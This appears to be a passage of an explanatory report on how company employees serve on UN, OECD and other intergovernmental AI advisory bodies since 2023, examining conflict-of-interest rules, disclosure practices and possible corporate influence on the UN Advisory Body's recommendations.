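# Company employees on UN and intergovernmental AI advisory bodies since 2023

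## Why company employees advise governments on AI, and how conflicts of interest are handled

Governments that want rules for artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin by asking experts what the technology can do and what could go wrong. Since 2023 several international organisations have set up groups for this purpose. The United Nations (UN) convened a High-Level Advisory Body in October 2023 and created a 40-member Scientific Panel in August 2025. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research for governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs its own expert groups, and the European Union (EU) has a scientific panel. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. These bodies write reports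 and recommendations but do not make law, and governments decide what to do with their advice.

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the few companies that build it. Those companies also hold test results, usage data and details of unreleased models that outsiders cannot see. But they gain or lose depending on what the advisers conclude. A report that treats a risk as serious, for example, may lead to compulsory tests, delays and costs. A company member, meaning an advisory body member whose main employer builds or sells AI, therefore brings both scarce knowledge and a stake in the outcome.

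### The case for company members, and the case against

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation, argued for including company employees in April 2025, while UN member states were negotiating the design of the Scientific Panel. It wrote that many AI breakthroughs come from private companies, so the panel should hear from the scientists who do that work. Otherwise, it argued, the panel's discussions might lose touch with how people build and use AI, and with its economic effects.

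The scientist who ran a company's safety test knows more about it than a professor who has only read the published version, including which versions failed, what the company left out and whether the method still works on the newest model. If a draft report gets such things wrong, perhaps nobody outside the company will notice. Banning everyone with a stake would also exclude a lot of experience. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, has faced this difficulty for decades, and its *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024) accepts that people's interests and activities contribute to their expertise.

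The scarcity of this knowledge is also an argument against appointing company employees. If only the company member has seen the unpublished results, the other members cannot check what she tells them. She could tilt a report without lying, by influencing which risks get a chapter, which studies count as solid and which sentences get a caveat. Companies also shape much of the evidence before advisers meet. Tony Oweke, in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, points out that industry funds much of AI research, which favours commercial applications over the study of effects on society. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, doubts that the Scientific Panel can stay free of industry influence when four of its forty experts work mainly for large US technology firms.

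Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found a related weakness in the panel's first publication. The panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it based its own claims about AI's abilities largely on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The critics objected that, without published declarations of members' interests, readers had to trust that members were independent. They did not allege corporate capture, in which a public body comes to serve the companies it should assess. Dignum had sat on the UN's earlier Advisory Body.

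That trust matters even if no company member does anything wrong. The *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels of the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report no matter how competent its authors are.

Much of the disagreement is over whether a body must give company employees seats to learn what they know, or could instead invite them to present evidence without joining its deliberations. Defenders of membership can reply that a spokesperson delivers a prepared position, while a scientist who works with colleagues for months will correct errors nobody thought to ask about. This is a good argument where the body needs employees' judgement and experience. It is weaker for unpublished data, since an employee bound by confidentiality cannot share the company's secrets in either role.

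### What counts as a conflict

The OECD's *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* define a conflict of interest as a clash between a public official's duty and private interests that "could improperly influence" the official's work. The definition carries over easily to outside advisers. It comes in three forms:

- An actual conflict exists when the person holds such an interest and has the relevant duty now. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company and is assessing a rule for that company's products has one.
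- A potential conflict would become actual if the person took on a relevant duty later. The same engineer has one if her panel is writing about AI in farming this year and plans to take up her employer's products next year.
- A perceived conflict, which the guidelines call "apparent", exists when private interests seem able to influence the work but in fact cannot. In its training slides the OECD (2026) uses the test of what a reasonable observer could perceive. An engineer who has left the company and sold her shares, but whose old job title still appears online, might face this suspicion.

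An actual conflict of interest does not imply wrongdoing. If the interest has corrupted the work, the OECD calls that misconduct or abuse of office instead.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that assesses climate research, uses "potential conflict" for circumstances that could lead a reasonable person to question someone's objectivity, which is close to what the OECD means by a perceived conflict. The IPCC (2024) also excludes interests that might arise in future because it considers them too speculative. A rule requiring members to declare "potential conflicts" can therefore mean different things depending on which organisation wrote it.

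The IPCC also distinguishes conflict of interest from bias. It treats bias as a strongly held view, and balances it by choosing a group whose members hold different views and come from different places. A conflict exists where someone could make a direct and material gain from what the report concludes. An engineer who sincerely thinks regulation is premature has a bias, which a colleague who thinks it overdue can offset. If she could also gain in this way through her stock options, she has a conflict, which adding colleagues with other views does not remove.

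An adviser's role can benefit her employer whatever the advisory body concludes. Both the IPCC and the World Health Organization (WHO) count an unfair advantage as a form of conflict of interest. For example, an adviser who reads confidential drafts might learn something useful to her employer before its competitors do.

### Four ways to take part

A company employee can contribute to an advisory body in four ways.

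1. As the company's representative. She presents its position, and everyone knows whose position it is. For that reason the WHO does not ask industry spokespersons for a declaration of interests; they come to its meetings to give information or views, and the independent experts make the assessment.
2. In a personal capacity. She serves as an individual expert and does not speak for her employer or take its instructions. The European Commission drew this line when it recruited an AI expert group in 2018, with one category for individuals in a personal capacity and another for people representing an interest that stakeholders share.
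3. As an outside reviewer. She comments on a draft, and the authors decide what to do with her comments. The WHO asks its peer reviewers for declarations, since a reviewer can still change a text.
4. Not at all. Under the EU's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the regulation that governs the EU's panel, a member may not be an employee of an AI provider during the term of office.

Serving in a personal capacity is the hardest of these to judge, because it sounds like a guarantee of independence. When the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced the Scientific Panel's proposed members in February 2026, he said all would serve in their personal capacity, "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. The ICC had also written that serving in this way ensures impartial work.

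Suppose an engineer at an AI developer joins an advisory body while keeping her salary and company shares. The body must assess a proposed rule that would require outside tests before release and delay her employer's next product by six months.

Because she serves in a personal capacity, the company is not allowed to tell her what to say, and she may support the rule even if the company opposes it. She has no authority to bind the company, so it can criticize the report even if she agreed to it.

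Her finances stay the same. The company still pays her, the delay may still lower the value of her shares, and the managers who decide on her next promotion may be responsible for the delayed product. She knows all this without being told. She has an actual conflict of interest under the OECD's definition, however her terms of appointment describe her. The WHO sensibly requires experts to declare their interests *because* they serve in a personal capacity. The value of their advice depends on their independence, so someone has to check that they are independent.

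### The tools for handling conflicts

To handle conflicts of interest, members first submit a declaration of interests, a written list of anything that could affect their impartiality. The IPCC's form covers employment, research funding, shares and stock options, patents and paid expert testimony. The WHO (2020) form also covers the employer's relevant interests, if the expert knows of them, and experts must submit it at least two weeks before the meeting or work begins.

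Under the OECD guidelines, registering an interest does not in itself resolve the conflict, so someone must then review the declaration. At the WHO, staff first separate trivial interests from significant ones. For a significant interest, they weigh how much it might sway the expert's judgement against the safeguards available, and consider whether another expert could do the job. The expert may then take part with the interest disclosed, stay out of part of the work or the final decision, or not take part at all. The WHO considers disclosure alone especially suitable for minor interests.

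Publication lets outsiders repeat the check, and practice varies widely:

- EMA's *European experts*, a searchable public database of 5,403 people, gives each expert's annual declaration, CV and graded level of interest.
- The WHO keeps the forms confidential but discloses relevant interests at the start of a meeting and in the resulting report.
- The IPCC keeps its forms confidential as well, with the leadership of each working group reading those of authors and a conflict-of-interest committee reading those of candidates for senior posts and any difficult cases passed on to it.

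The WHO also publishes the names of proposed advisers at least two weeks in advance, so that the public can report interests an expert did not disclose. According to its guidelines, disclosure only mitigates a conflict, by letting others treat the expert's views with suitable caution.

Recusal goes further, because the member steps aside from a discussion or decision in which she has an interest. The IPCC lets people resolve a conflict in this way or by selling the interest. For medicines, EMA's *Handling competing interests* describes a rule that excludes an expert with a current interest in a product from procedures on that product and on others for the same condition. This works well when a committee's agenda consists of separate products, but it would be much harder to apply to a general report on AI, in which half the chapters may concern the employer's business. A rule strict enough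 to cover most of the conflict would leave a company member with little to do.

Some limits apply to the makeup of the group as a whole. The WHO aims for most experts at its scientific meetings to have declared no interest that could create a conflict, and for the chair to have none. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* for the Scientific Panel allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. This limit applies to each company separately, so it does not cap the total number of seats that AI companies can hold.

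### The UN's general rules for outside experts

Besides any rules an AI body adopts for itself, the UN has general rules for "experts on mission", people who carry out assignments for it without joining its staff. Under the UN's 2002 *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (ST/SGB/2002/9), these experts sign a promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside source. They may not use their position, or knowledge gained from it, to benefit themselves or anyone else, and they may not pass on unpublished information without permission.

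UN rules bar experts from helping manage a business, or holding a financial interest in one, if they or the business could benefit from their UN position. An expert in that situation must either dispose of the financial interest or formally step aside from the matter. Experts may hold ordinary outside jobs that are compatible with their UN work. In the UN's *Proposed Regulations governing the status, basic rights and duties of officials* (2001), the Secretary-General explained that the ban on outside pay applies only to pay for the UN work itself. An engineer with shares could therefore keep her job and salary, but might have to sell the shares or step aside from the matter.

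The disclosure rules are much weaker. Experts file a financial statement only if the Secretary-General asks for one. The UN keeps the statement confidential and uses it only to decide whether a conflict exists. The Secretary-General makes that decision in consultation with whoever appointed the expert.

It is uncertain whether these rules bind unpaid AI advisers. People can be covered without pay or a contract. The regulations give the example of UN human rights rapporteurs, who can have expert-on-mission status without signing a consultant contract because a UN organ has given them a task. The regulations are also part of the terms of appointment of experts on mission whom the General Assembly appoints. They probably apply to the Scientific Panel, because the General Assembly appoints its members and the UN's *FAQ* describes the panel as established within the United Nations. But the UN's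 call for candidates, which described the position as unpaid and in a personal capacity, did not mention expert-on-mission status or the 2002 regulations. The terms of reference that the UN (2025) issued for another unpaid group, the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, do not mention the regulations either, although they do require members to declare potential conflicts.

### Six questions for every body

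How an advisory body deals with company members depends on its answers to six questions:

1. Who picks the members, and is there a limit on company seats?
2. In what capacity do company employees take part?
3. What must members declare? A rule that covers only personal shareholdings may miss an employer's interests.
4. Who reads the declarations, and does anyone publish them?
5. Must a member with a conflict step aside, and from what?
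6. Who has the last word on the text, and how do readers learn of dissent? Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, for instance, the chair of the Safety Report decides when the panel that comments on drafts cannot agree, so a company employee who only sends in comments has no veto.

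## The UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI, 2023 to 2024

Guterres convened the UN's Advisory Body on 26 October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together. One of its two chairs was a senior Google executive. Its members published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024, so outsiders can count the company seats and also compare the two texts to see whether the changes favoured companies.

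### How the UN chose the members

The Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, with "interested companies" among the intended participants. When the UN opened a public call for nominations in 2023, it planned a smaller group than it eventually appointed. *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, an early UN web page, gives the size as "up to 32 experts".

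Nominators had three weeks to submit names. Soon after the call opened, 28 civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups Access Now and ARTICLE 19, objected to the deadline in a letter to Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (Global Partners Digital, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*). Civil society networks choose joint candidates by forming a committee, collecting names and deliberating, which they could not do in three weeks. A short deadline hinders a company or ministry much less, because it can nominate one of its own people with a single signature. The organisations also complained that the UN would judge nominees on their "suitability" without explaining what that meant or what mix of members it wanted.

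The organisations asked for six more weeks, the selection criteria, guaranteed seats for civil society and publication of the nominations afterwards. They wanted the guarantee because the wording had changed. The 2020 roadmap had counted civil society groups among the participants, while the 2023 call said only that the UN "may" include them. So at this stage the organisations were worried about being included at all, and their letter did not ask for a cap on company seats or for declarations of interests.

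The UN received over 2,000 nominations, according to its page *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Guterres chose 38 members from the names that governments and the open call had supplied. Gill joined as member secretary, bringing the body to 39 people from 33 countries. Some seats did go to civil society, including one to Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan. The UN page gives the number of nominations but not the nominees' names or the criteria that the letter had asked for.

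The terms of reference required balance by gender, age, region and field of expertise. They also named four sectors (governments, the private sector, civil society and academia) but set no minimum or maximum for any of them.

### Five company members

Five of the 39 members on the UN's original list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), worked for businesses that build or sell AI.

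| Member | Post in October 2023 | Country on the UN's list |
|---|---|---|
| James Manyika (co-chair) | Senior vice president, Google-Alphabet | Zimbabwe |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Albania |
| Natasha Crampton | Chief responsible AI officer, Microsoft | New Zealand |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Chief technology officer, Sony Group | Japan |
| Nazneen Rajani | Lead researcher, Hugging Face | India |

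These five held 13 per cent of the seats. The body's members came from 33 countries, but four of the five worked for companies with headquarters in the United States. None of those four is listed as American in the last column. Guterres later told reporters that half the members came from the global North and half from the South. If the UN sorted people by the countries on its list, a Google executive and a Hugging Face researcher counted towards the South. No Chinese company had a seat, and China's two members both came from research institutions.

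This narrow count excludes Ran Balicer, who oversees the use of AI at Israel's largest health-care organisation, and Ian Bremmer, whose firm Eurasia Group sells political risk advice. It would also exclude anyone who held shares in AI companies but worked elsewhere, because the list gives members' posts but not their investments.

But a co-chair matters more than one seat in 39 suggests, because chairs normally influence what a group discusses and when it considers a draft finished. Manyika shared the chair with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. Both also sat on the body's Executive Committee, as did Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford University, according to the byline of *What Global AI Governance Must Do*, by Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues. Kitano also sat on the Expert Advisory Panel of the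 Safety Report, and Manyika later joined the ITU's Global Commission, according to ITU's *Commissioner — James Manyika*.

At least two members changed jobs during the year. The UN's later list, *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, has Rajani as founder and chief executive of Collinear AI, so she had moved from one AI company to another and presumably acquired a founder's stake. Artigas had left the Spanish government by January 2024, and from then on neither chair was a serving minister. Rajani and Artigas both stayed on the body. Murati announced in late September 2024, after the final report was out, that she was leaving OpenAI. The terms of reference do not cover such moves, so they did not require members to report a new employer or new shares.

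### Representatives or individuals?

The UN's position was that all members served in a personal capacity, but some press coverage presented them as company representatives. In *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance*, Mukherjee (2023) of Reuters counted Kitano, Murati and Crampton among "the executives representing technology companies". Gizmodo's headline, *UN Asks Google, Microsoft to Help It Figure Out How Risky AI*, went further by implying that the UN had invited the companies themselves.

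The journalists' mistake was partly understandable, because Guterres himself described the members as "representing governments, the private sector, the academia, the civil society" at Davos in January 2024, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*. The terms of reference likewise required the Executive Committee to represent all stakeholder groups. The UN wanted members who spoke only for themselves, but it also wanted every sector to see its own people in the group. Those aims do not fit together very well, since an executive can fill the private sector's place only because of who employs her.

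Kitano defended the arrangement at the same event, saying the interim report gave "our independent view" as individual experts, not the views of their organisations. Guterres said he had given the group no instructions, and that members had argued from their own ideas, not from anyone's programme or interests. But he was not well placed to know how members had argued, since he also said he had interacted with the group only twice.

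Manyika, who had been there throughout, said the debates reflected "the vantage points and expertise that people brought", which is a more modest and believable claim. Someone who has spent years at Google will see AI partly from Google's vantage point, even if nobody tells him to. All these statements come from a press event where the members sat beside the man who had appointed them. They are useful as the members' own account of the process, but they cannot establish whether employers' interests affected it.

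### No conflict rules, and no company money

The terms of reference appear in both reports and are nine short paragraphs long. They contain no rule on conflicts of interest, disclosure or recusal, and do not specify how the body makes decisions or what the co-chairs may do.

Neither report includes a declaration of interests from any member. Members may have given the UN confidential declarations, but the terms did not require any or mention the UN's general rules for outside experts. The members' biographies on the UN's website show the most obvious interest, a member's employer, and the other committees each member sits on, but not shares or stock options.

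In the UN AI Advisory Body's interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the members wrote that international governance efforts must earn public trust, "including by preventing conflicts of interest". They did not explain how their own body was preventing them. Dignum, a member, later criticised the Scientific Panel for its unpublished declarations.

One clause in the terms seems to favour industry, because it required the Advisory Body to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in the governance of AI. A state's right to regulate comes from its laws, but it is unclear what a company's prerogative to govern AI would be. The phrase may refer to technical standards, many of which come from industry. A critic could also read it as an instruction not to interfere with self-regulation. But the company members are unlikely to have written the clause as members, since the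 terms refer to the selection of members in the future tense and so probably predate it. The interim report also shows that the members did not treat the clause as a ban on binding rules.

The UN paid for the work with voluntary contributions from outside its regular budget. In the final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the members thank fourteen donors:

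- eleven governments: the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom
- the European Union
- the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, which groups French-speaking countries
- the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation and the only private donor

No AI company is on the list of contributors, which covers contributions in kind as well as money and gives no amounts. Any questions it raises are about governments, because Germany, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates each had a serving official on the body they were helping to fund.

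Civil society groups later pressed harder on conflicts of interest than they had in 2023. While states were designing the Scientific Panel, ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) called for safeguards against "corporate capture" and for continuing disclosure of interests.

### From seven functions to seven recommendations

In the interim report of December 2023, the body's members set out seven functions that one or more institutions would need to perform. They proposed no institutions and left the choice of form for later. Under the seventh function, compliance and accountability, they wrote that they could not rule out a need for "legally binding norms and enforcement" at the global level.

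The UN's press release, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), made this function sound firmer than it was by describing it as "developing binding accountability norms". The members used their strongest language on the subject elsewhere in the interim report, under the principle that AI must serve the public interest. There they rejected reliance on self-regulation alone and wrote that "binding norms enforced by member states consistently are needed" so that public interests prevail over private ones.

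The final report makes seven recommendations. They match the seven functions only approximately, because some recommendations serve several functions.

| Function in the interim report | Closest proposal in the final report |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess AI's direction and effects regularly | Scientific panel with an annual report |
| 2. Make rules compatible through a global framework | Policy dialogue, twice a year |
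| 3. Harmonise standards and safety frameworks | AI standards exchange |
| 4. Help countries develop and use AI | Capacity development network |
| 5. Share talent, computing power and data | The same network, a global fund and a data framework |
| 6. Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response | Voluntary sharing of serious incidents within the policy dialogue |
| 7. Compliance and accountability | None |

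The seventh recommendation was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the others. The body therefore proposed the functions that would help or inform countries, but mostly left out those that would constrain developers.

The members also considered an international AI agency, since their terms of reference had invited them to recommend the functions, form and timeline of one, but they wrote that "we are not recommending this action currently". They said such an agency could one day, for example, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states and companies keep to international obligations. They suggested that reasons to create it might include the prospect of uncontrollable AI or signs of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the same passage they warned that if governments wait for a threat to emerge, they may respond too late,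 which is an argument for building the agency early and fits poorly with the decision not to propose one.

### Why there was no agency and no binding norms

Someone who suspects the companies of influencing the outcome could make a decent case. A Google executive co-chaired the body, and the functions most likely to restrict Google were dropped. Under the surviving proposals, technology companies would join the standards exchange and contribute to the policy dialogue, and the global fund's board would include people from the private sector.

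Between the two reports, the members received more than 250 written submissions and held 18 expert sessions on particular subjects. According to their summary, private-sector contributors often stressed clear policies and the use of existing regulatory frameworks to keep AI markets competitive. Some of the international and civil society organisations wanted a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The final report was much closer to what the private sector had asked for.

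The companies were not alone in opposing new UN mechanisms for AI. The best-documented opposition came from the United States government. In its feedback on the interim report, it called any proposals for "new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. It preferred to strengthen existing UN agencies, and it asked the members to make clear that their recommendations were expert analysis and not a call for action in upcoming UN negotiations.

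In the final report, the members put part of the blame on governments, writing that states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation and that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers. According to the feedback they had received, enforcement would need a treaty first. Only states can sign a treaty or fund such an agency, so their reluctance would have been a good reason for caution even if the body had had no company members.

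American opposition does not fully explain why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency. Few governments are willing to pay for one, which makes it harder to propose than a panel of volunteers that one powerful government opposes. The United States objected to a scientific panel, a fund and a UN role in standards, and the Advisory Body recommended all three anyway. Other governments had different views. Guterres reported at Davos that China wanted the UN at the centre of the discussion, and Manyika said that the large countries that had commented did not want a patchwork of rules.

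State opposition and company influence are also hard to separate. A company can lobby its own government, which then objects in its own name, and the written record would look the same without the lobbying. The American feedback praised the private sector's "unique expertise" and supported industry-led standards development. Manyika was also vice-chair of the committee that advises the US president on AI, and the Advisory Body presented its work to that committee in May 2024. Nothing in the published record connects Manyika with the American feedback, but evidence of state opposition does not rule out company influence on the result.

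Timing was another reason the recommendations were modest. In the interim report, the members had expected scientific assessment to take 6 to 12 months to set up, the negotiation of norms 24 to 36 months, and enforcement, monitoring and emergency response about 36. By September 2024 they were concentrating on "what could realistically be achieved within a year". A one-year plan would have left out global enforcement whoever sat on the body, but it could have included a first step, such as asking states to begin treaty talks. The timetable therefore helps explain why the members did not recommend an agency, but is a weaker explanation for why they did not say how to start working towards one.

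When a *Financial Times* journalist at Davos asked about disagreements among members, Manyika mentioned a divide between North and South, an early debate over present and long-term risks, and an argument about how soon to propose particular institutions. Schaake told reporters that, in the argument over institutions, some members had wanted to "put a marker down now" because otherwise nobody would care about the report. Schaake had answered that, after about six weeks of meetings, it would be too ambitious to claim to know how to govern AI globally. Manyika praised Schaake as one of the most thoughtful voices in that discussion.

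Schaake, the only member on record as urging caution about institutions, was a former politician at a university. This weakens the claim that company members imposed the caution on everyone else. However, her argument concerned only the interim report, and it was about haste, which was a good reason to wait in December 2023 but a weaker one after nine more months of work. The members' account of the final stage is vaguer. They wrote that they had sometimes hesitated between what seemed feasible and "lofty ambition", and had resolved to pursue both.

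Global rules might not have hurt Google or Microsoft. Manyika said at Davos that companies, like governments, wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules. A single international standard can be cheaper for a large company than dozens of national ones. This reasoning does not extend to an agency with inspectors, and the published texts do not show what any of the five company members thought of one.

States' reluctance and the short timetable are together enough to explain why the body proposed neither an agency nor binding norms, though company influence may also have contributed.

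### The less visible changes

Some smaller changes are harder to explain. In the interim report, the members listed a task called risk classification, which meant assessing "existing and upcoming AI models on a risk scale" from untenable to low or no risk. They thought an institution could take this on within 6 to 12 months. A UN rating of "untenable" would be a far more immediate problem for a company about to release a model than a treaty years away.

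The recommended scientific panel would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on AI and development, and occasional reports on new issues. The members also suggested "risk thresholds" as an early topic for the policy dialogue. Governments would therefore discuss where to set the thresholds, but neither the panel nor any other expert body would have the job of determining which models had crossed them.

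The interim report also called for scientific assessment to include "arrangements with companies on access to information". The final report still called for companies to share more with the wider AI community, and it cited the gap in knowledge between companies and everyone else as a reason to create a panel. But the panel's proposed mandate included no way to obtain information from companies.

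Timing cannot explain the missing classification, because the members had listed it among the fastest tasks. There are other innocent explanations. According to the American feedback, AI researchers disagree about what evidence would justify strong claims about current or future systems, so rating individual models would have caused persistent disputes. A panel of 30 to 50 volunteers, meeting in person perhaps twice a year, could also hardly test every new model. Both reasons are sensible, but the recommendation does not give them or any others.

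If companies softened the text anywhere, they more likely did so here than on the more prominent question of whether to create an agency, because these changes removed a specific, near-term burden on developers and outsiders were less likely to notice them. This suggests only a motive and an opportunity. Proof would require drafts, minutes or a member's testimony about who asked for what. The reports include no drafts or minutes. The interim report lists five working groups, including one on international institutions, but doesn't show who sat on each.

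The interim report made data governance a guiding principle but gave it no function of its own. During the consultations, critics complained that the members had not properly explained how the ways companies obtain training data and keep its sources secret threaten people's rights and concentrate economic power. In response, the final report devoted a full recommendation to a global AI data framework, which would set common standards on where training data comes from and how developers may use it. The members compared the market for such data to a "wild west" and wrote that the framework must prevent "capture by commercial or other interests".

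Developers who prefer not to reveal their data sources had little to gain from this, and company members would probably have left it out if they had controlled the text. Companies could have accepted it, since the body's members added that the results need not be binding law and could take the form of model contracts. Still, the subject became more prominent between the two reports, which counts against a simple explanation of corporate capture.

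Both reports contain plenty of harsh criticism of companies, but this is weaker evidence of independence, since Manyika was willing to sign such criticism. In December 2023 he signed an article, with Bremmer (2023) as first author, complaining that "a handful of CEOs" and market actors in a few countries were driving AI development. A Google executive can agree with that without harming Google. A duty to open models to inspection would have been a better test of independence.

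The members also favoured their own way of working. They recommended that experts on the future scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, and that the UN appoint them through a mix of nominations "comparable to how the Advisory Body was established". They wanted the panel to be independent and impartial. But their recommendation has no provision for declarations of interests or recusal, even though they noted concerns in the same section that financial interests were distorting corporate AI research.

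### What "majority consensus" hides

Both reports open or close with a statement that the text "represents a majority consensus". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous" rather than "unilateral". According to the statement, no member has to endorse every point, and members' organisations do not endorse the text.

The phrase combines two decision rules, consensus and majority. At the UN, consensus usually means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a text. A majority of the body's 39 members would be 20, so the five company members would have needed 15 allies to carry a point and could not have stopped one that the other 34 supported. Under strict consensus, a single company member could have blocked a proposal for an agency. The terms of reference do not specify which rule applied, and the reports contain no vote counts.

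They contain no dissents either, so even a reader who trusts every member cannot tell how close any decision was. The company members could have argued against the data framework and lost, then argued against model ratings and won. Or they could have supported the ratings, and government officials could have removed the ratings anyway. In both cases the public would read the same sentence about majority consensus.

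The formula let Crampton work on the report without committing Microsoft to any line of it. It also let Abeba Birhane, who audits the large datasets used to train AI, put her name to a text from a body co-chaired by a Google executive without endorsing every compromise in it. The members produced the final report in under three months, and they might have needed much longer if all 39 had had to defend each paragraph.

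The leaders appeared united in public. Artigas and Manyika jointly introduced the final report in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, where they praised AI's potential but objected that too many countries were left out of key policy discussions. Bremmer's own outlet, GZERO Media, reported in *What the UN sees in AI* that he chaired a launch event where Artigas, Manyika and two other members appeared with the UN's human rights chief and the chief technology officer of the Chinese company Alibaba. In October, Bremmer and Schaake (2024) wrote that the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement that UN member states had adopted the month before, showed there was still hope for international cooperation.

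Bremmer had also said at Davos that there was "a lot of debate and disagreement" within the group, though none about its basic principles. A short note under each recommendation naming any dissenters and their objections would have shown what members disagreed about and whether they split by employer. Without such notes, the public cannot know whether the five company members supported the body's decision against an agency.

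## The expert groups of the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD's AI experts form a standing network, unlike the Advisory Body, which finished its work in September 2024. Governments have renewed the network every year since it first met in 2020. In July 2024 it merged with the experts of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and the combined network has more than 500 participants from government, business, universities and civil society. OECD staff write reports with the participants' help, and governments decide whether to publish them. Company employees therefore have several chances to influence a text, but they don't vote on the final version.

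### How two networks became one

In 2018 the OECD set up an informal expert group on AI, whose proposal became the basis for the OECD AI Principles of May 2019. Its successor network, ONE AI, split into groups on subjects such as risk, incidents and possible futures. It advises a working party of national officials responsible for AI policy.

Fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI as a separate body in June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). Its experts worked in four groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The OECD housed GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to expire in December 2023. GPAI's members could not agree on a new one, so they extended it by six months. They considered moving the secretariat elsewhere but chose to merge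 GPAI with the OECD's AI work, on terms settled in June 2024 (GPAI, 2024).

The partnership had 44 member countries when the OECD (2024) announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi. It now has 46 and the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Ministers meet in a Council, and a Plenary of government delegates approves reports and the work programme. Business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community can speak in the Plenary as observers, but only governments decide. Business also has a place on the smaller Steering Group, which prepares proposals for the Plenary and can put forward projects but makes no decisions.

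Governments supply most of the money. The secretariat relies mainly on the OECD's core budget, and members that do not already contribute to that budget pay 20,000 euros a year. The merger terms also allow voluntary contributions to particular projects and do not limit who may make them.

### Three routes for a company employee

In July 2024, about two weeks after the merger, the OECD (2024) issued terms of reference for ONE AI that contain the main rules for participants. An employee of an AI company can join a group in three ways.

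1. A government nominates her. Each OECD country may put forward two members per group, and the terms do not require them to be officials.
2. Business at OECD nominates her. This association, also known by the initials BIAC, speaks for companies at the OECD, much as another recognised body speaks for trade unions.
3. The secretariat or a group's co-chairs invite her, because she has specialised knowledge or because the group lacks people like her.

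Companies used more than one of these routes from the start. In the 2018 expert group, employees of IBM and Microsoft joined through Business at OECD, while employees of OpenAI and DeepMind were invited experts, according to the OECD's list of participants. A company therefore did not need the business association's support to have an employee in the group.

GPAI used to let experts nominate themselves or be nominated by its members. The merger terms provide only for nomination by member countries and invitation by the secretariat. This change probably hurt independent researchers without ministry contacts more than it hurt Microsoft, since large companies have government affairs staff who know the relevant officials.

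No rule caps the share of company employees in the groups or the number from any one company, though the secretariat tries to balance sectors, regions and genders. Under the terms, Business at OECD may appoint two members to each group, and any further people it sends count as observers. Observers take part in discussions like everyone else, and the terms describe "no substantive difference" between the two kinds of status, except that members may get priority when a meeting room is too small. Company employees whom a government or the secretariat brings in do not count towards the business association's two places.

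The terms also give the nominating organisation some continuing power. Participants serve for a year at a time, after which the organisation that nominated them may recommend renewal or send someone else. If an engineer nominated by Business at OECD spent the year arguing for compulsory outside tests that most of the association's member companies oppose, the association could recommend a replacement, although the co-chairs could keep her in the group. The UN's Advisory Body had no such annual review by nominators.

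### Expert or representative of business?

The UN insisted that its advisers served in a personal capacity. The OECD's terms don't use that phrase, but they require participants to exercise judgement "irrespective of personal interests" and of the interests of whoever appointed them, which is close to what the UN meant. However, they also describe the network as including representatives of governments, the private sector and other groups. Under the terms, participation usually depends on a person's job.

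A participant who changes jobs must inform the secretariat and the body that nominated her, which then decides whether she should stay. The Advisory Body's terms had no such rule. The nominating body only has to consider whether she still suits the seat, and nobody has to ask whether she has acquired shares in her new employer.

Business at OECD does not claim to be neutral. In its *2026 Policy Group Profiles*, it calls on the OECD to make productivity growth a priority and complains that barriers, bureaucracy and taxes have made business less dynamic. Its digital committee meets twice a month, and Business at OECD says the committee's members attend the OECD's official meetings on digital policy, including some expert groups. A business association should be free to argue for its members, and the OECD is open about this one doing so, but a difficulty arises when the same people also take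 part as experts.

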